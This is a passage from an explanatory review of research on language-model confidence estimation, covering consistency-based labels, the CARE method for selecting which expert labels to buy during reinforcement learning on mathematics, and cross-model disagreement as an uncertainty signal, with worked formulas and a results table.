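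The third-person explanation doesn't fully account for the original arithmetic result, because all the test questions were in a single category. A model that had learned only its average accuracy in that category would give every question the same confidence, so it couldn't reach a correlation of 0.99. The model may have learned finer patterns, such as which numbers it tends to get wrong. Or the added weights may have learned to do the multiplication, since the probability that the original model gives the correct option is much easier to predict once that option has been identified. This would fit the middle-layer result, because half a network has fewer steps for the calculation. But it couldn't explain results on factual questions, such as when a bridge opened, because those answers can't be calculated.

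Basing confidence on consistency can also be the best available strategy. As in the example of a hundred questions, a model that can't distinguish its repeated errors from its right answers should be equally confident in all of them, and the key only helps set that level of confidence. Correlation doesn't measure this correction. The medical result therefore shows that the key didn't enable the model to identify most of its confident errors, but not that the key was useless.

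Yax and colleagues didn't train any models on output consistency itself, so they couldn't compare the two kinds of label directly. Their models were also small and compressed to save memory, and larger models that reason before answering might learn more. But the results fit the earlier suggestion that an answer key added so little for Asaria and colleagues because a model trained with the key relies on much the same signals when the questions are unfamiliar.

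### Which labels are worth buying?

People may have to pay experts to grade answers, so it matters how many graded answers a model needs. Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) that a fairly small set is enough to train useful confidence estimates. More recent work examines which answers to pay experts to grade when most of the training relies on majority votes.

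Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied this problem in mathematics. Their reinforcement learning method turns each reward into an "advantage", which depends on the other samples for the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

In the bridge example, a majority vote gives the six replies of 1931 an advantage of about +0.8 each and the other four −1.2. With the correct year, the three replies of 1928 would get +1.5 and the other seven −0.7. The researchers measure a label's value by the distance between these two lists of advantages. That distance is 6.0, close to the maximum of 6.3 for ten samples, so the correct answer would change the training a lot.

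One can't compute this distance before buying the label. Their method, CARE, therefore trains two small classifiers on the labels it has already bought, using hidden states, the spread of answers and the length of replies:

1. One classifier estimates how likely the majority answer is to be right. CARE keeps majority-vote labels for the questions where this chance is highest.
2. For the remaining questions, the other classifier estimates how much a correct label would change the advantages.
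3. CARE buys labels for the questions with the highest estimates, up to 20% of the total, and discards the rest.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on six sets of mathematics problems for three Qwen3 base models.

| Training labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% bought at random, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| CARE, with 20% bought | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
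| Answer key for every question | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

With a fifth of the labels, CARE achieved between 55% and 88% of the full answer key's advantage over majority votes. Labels chosen at random added almost nothing, because the many remaining wrong votes still misled the model. Much of CARE's success seems to come from discarding doubtful questions. When the researchers selected labels by the true distance but kept majority votes for every other question, the models did worse than with CARE.

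These comparisons of self-generated and outside labels are direct, but they measure accuracy in mathematics, not self-knowledge. The best labels to buy for self-knowledge would probably be different. If all ten samples answer 1931, they all get the same reward whether that answer is right or wrong, so every advantage is 0. CARE's measure therefore gives no value to a label that would expose a unanimous error, even though the model can't detect such an error from its samples.

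Someone training a model's confidence should also mark some unanimous answers. In the example of a hundred questions, 80% of the 75 unanimous answers are correct. Marking a random 20 of them would estimate that accuracy with a typical error of about 8 percentage points, which would be enough to correct much of the overconfidence.

### Comparing answers with other models

Another model can provide outside information without an answer key. Tan and colleagues' cross-model probe needed labelled examples, but Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare only the text of the answers. They compute

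own disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's answers

total disagreement = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of other models

The extra disagreement across models is the total disagreement minus the model's own. Suppose a model answers 1931 every time, and a quarter of the other models' replies give the same year. If matching years have a similarity of 1 and different years 0, the model's own disagreement is 0 and the total is 0.75, all of which comes from comparing its answers with the other models' replies.

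The researchers tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including trivia, translation and summaries. To keep the number of samples equal, they compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five. Averaged over the models, total disagreement had a higher AUROC than a model's own disagreement on every task. The gain was largest on HotpotQA, at 0.15. On SimpleQA, using total disagreement raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

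Disagreement across models was particularly useful for detecting confident errors. Among the 5% of answers with the least disagreement within a model, disagreement across models was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore object to Xue and colleagues' approach, which consults a second model only when the first model's own answers show moderate disagreement. This saves computation but leaves errors unchecked when the first model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

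But disagreement across models can't replace disagreement among a model's own answers. On TriviaQA, cross-model disagreement alone was a worse guide to when to abstain than the model's own disagreement, and the sum of the two was the best. The method also helps less when a question has many good answers. For example, two models may write very different but correct summaries of the same article.

Different models often lack the same facts, but that matters less here. If none of them has learned when the bridge opened, their guesses will probably differ, and the disagreement will correctly signal doubt. The method fails if they have all learned the same wrong date. Stronger models seem to share more errors, so the gains for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters may not carry over to the best current ones.

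Disagreement between models could also provide training labels by marking questions on which a model is confident but other models contradict it. Hamidieh and colleagues used disagreement only to judge answers, so their experiments don't show whether a model could learn to recognise such questions without consulting other models. Results from Yax and colleagues suggest that it would succeed mainly on subjects close to those in its training.
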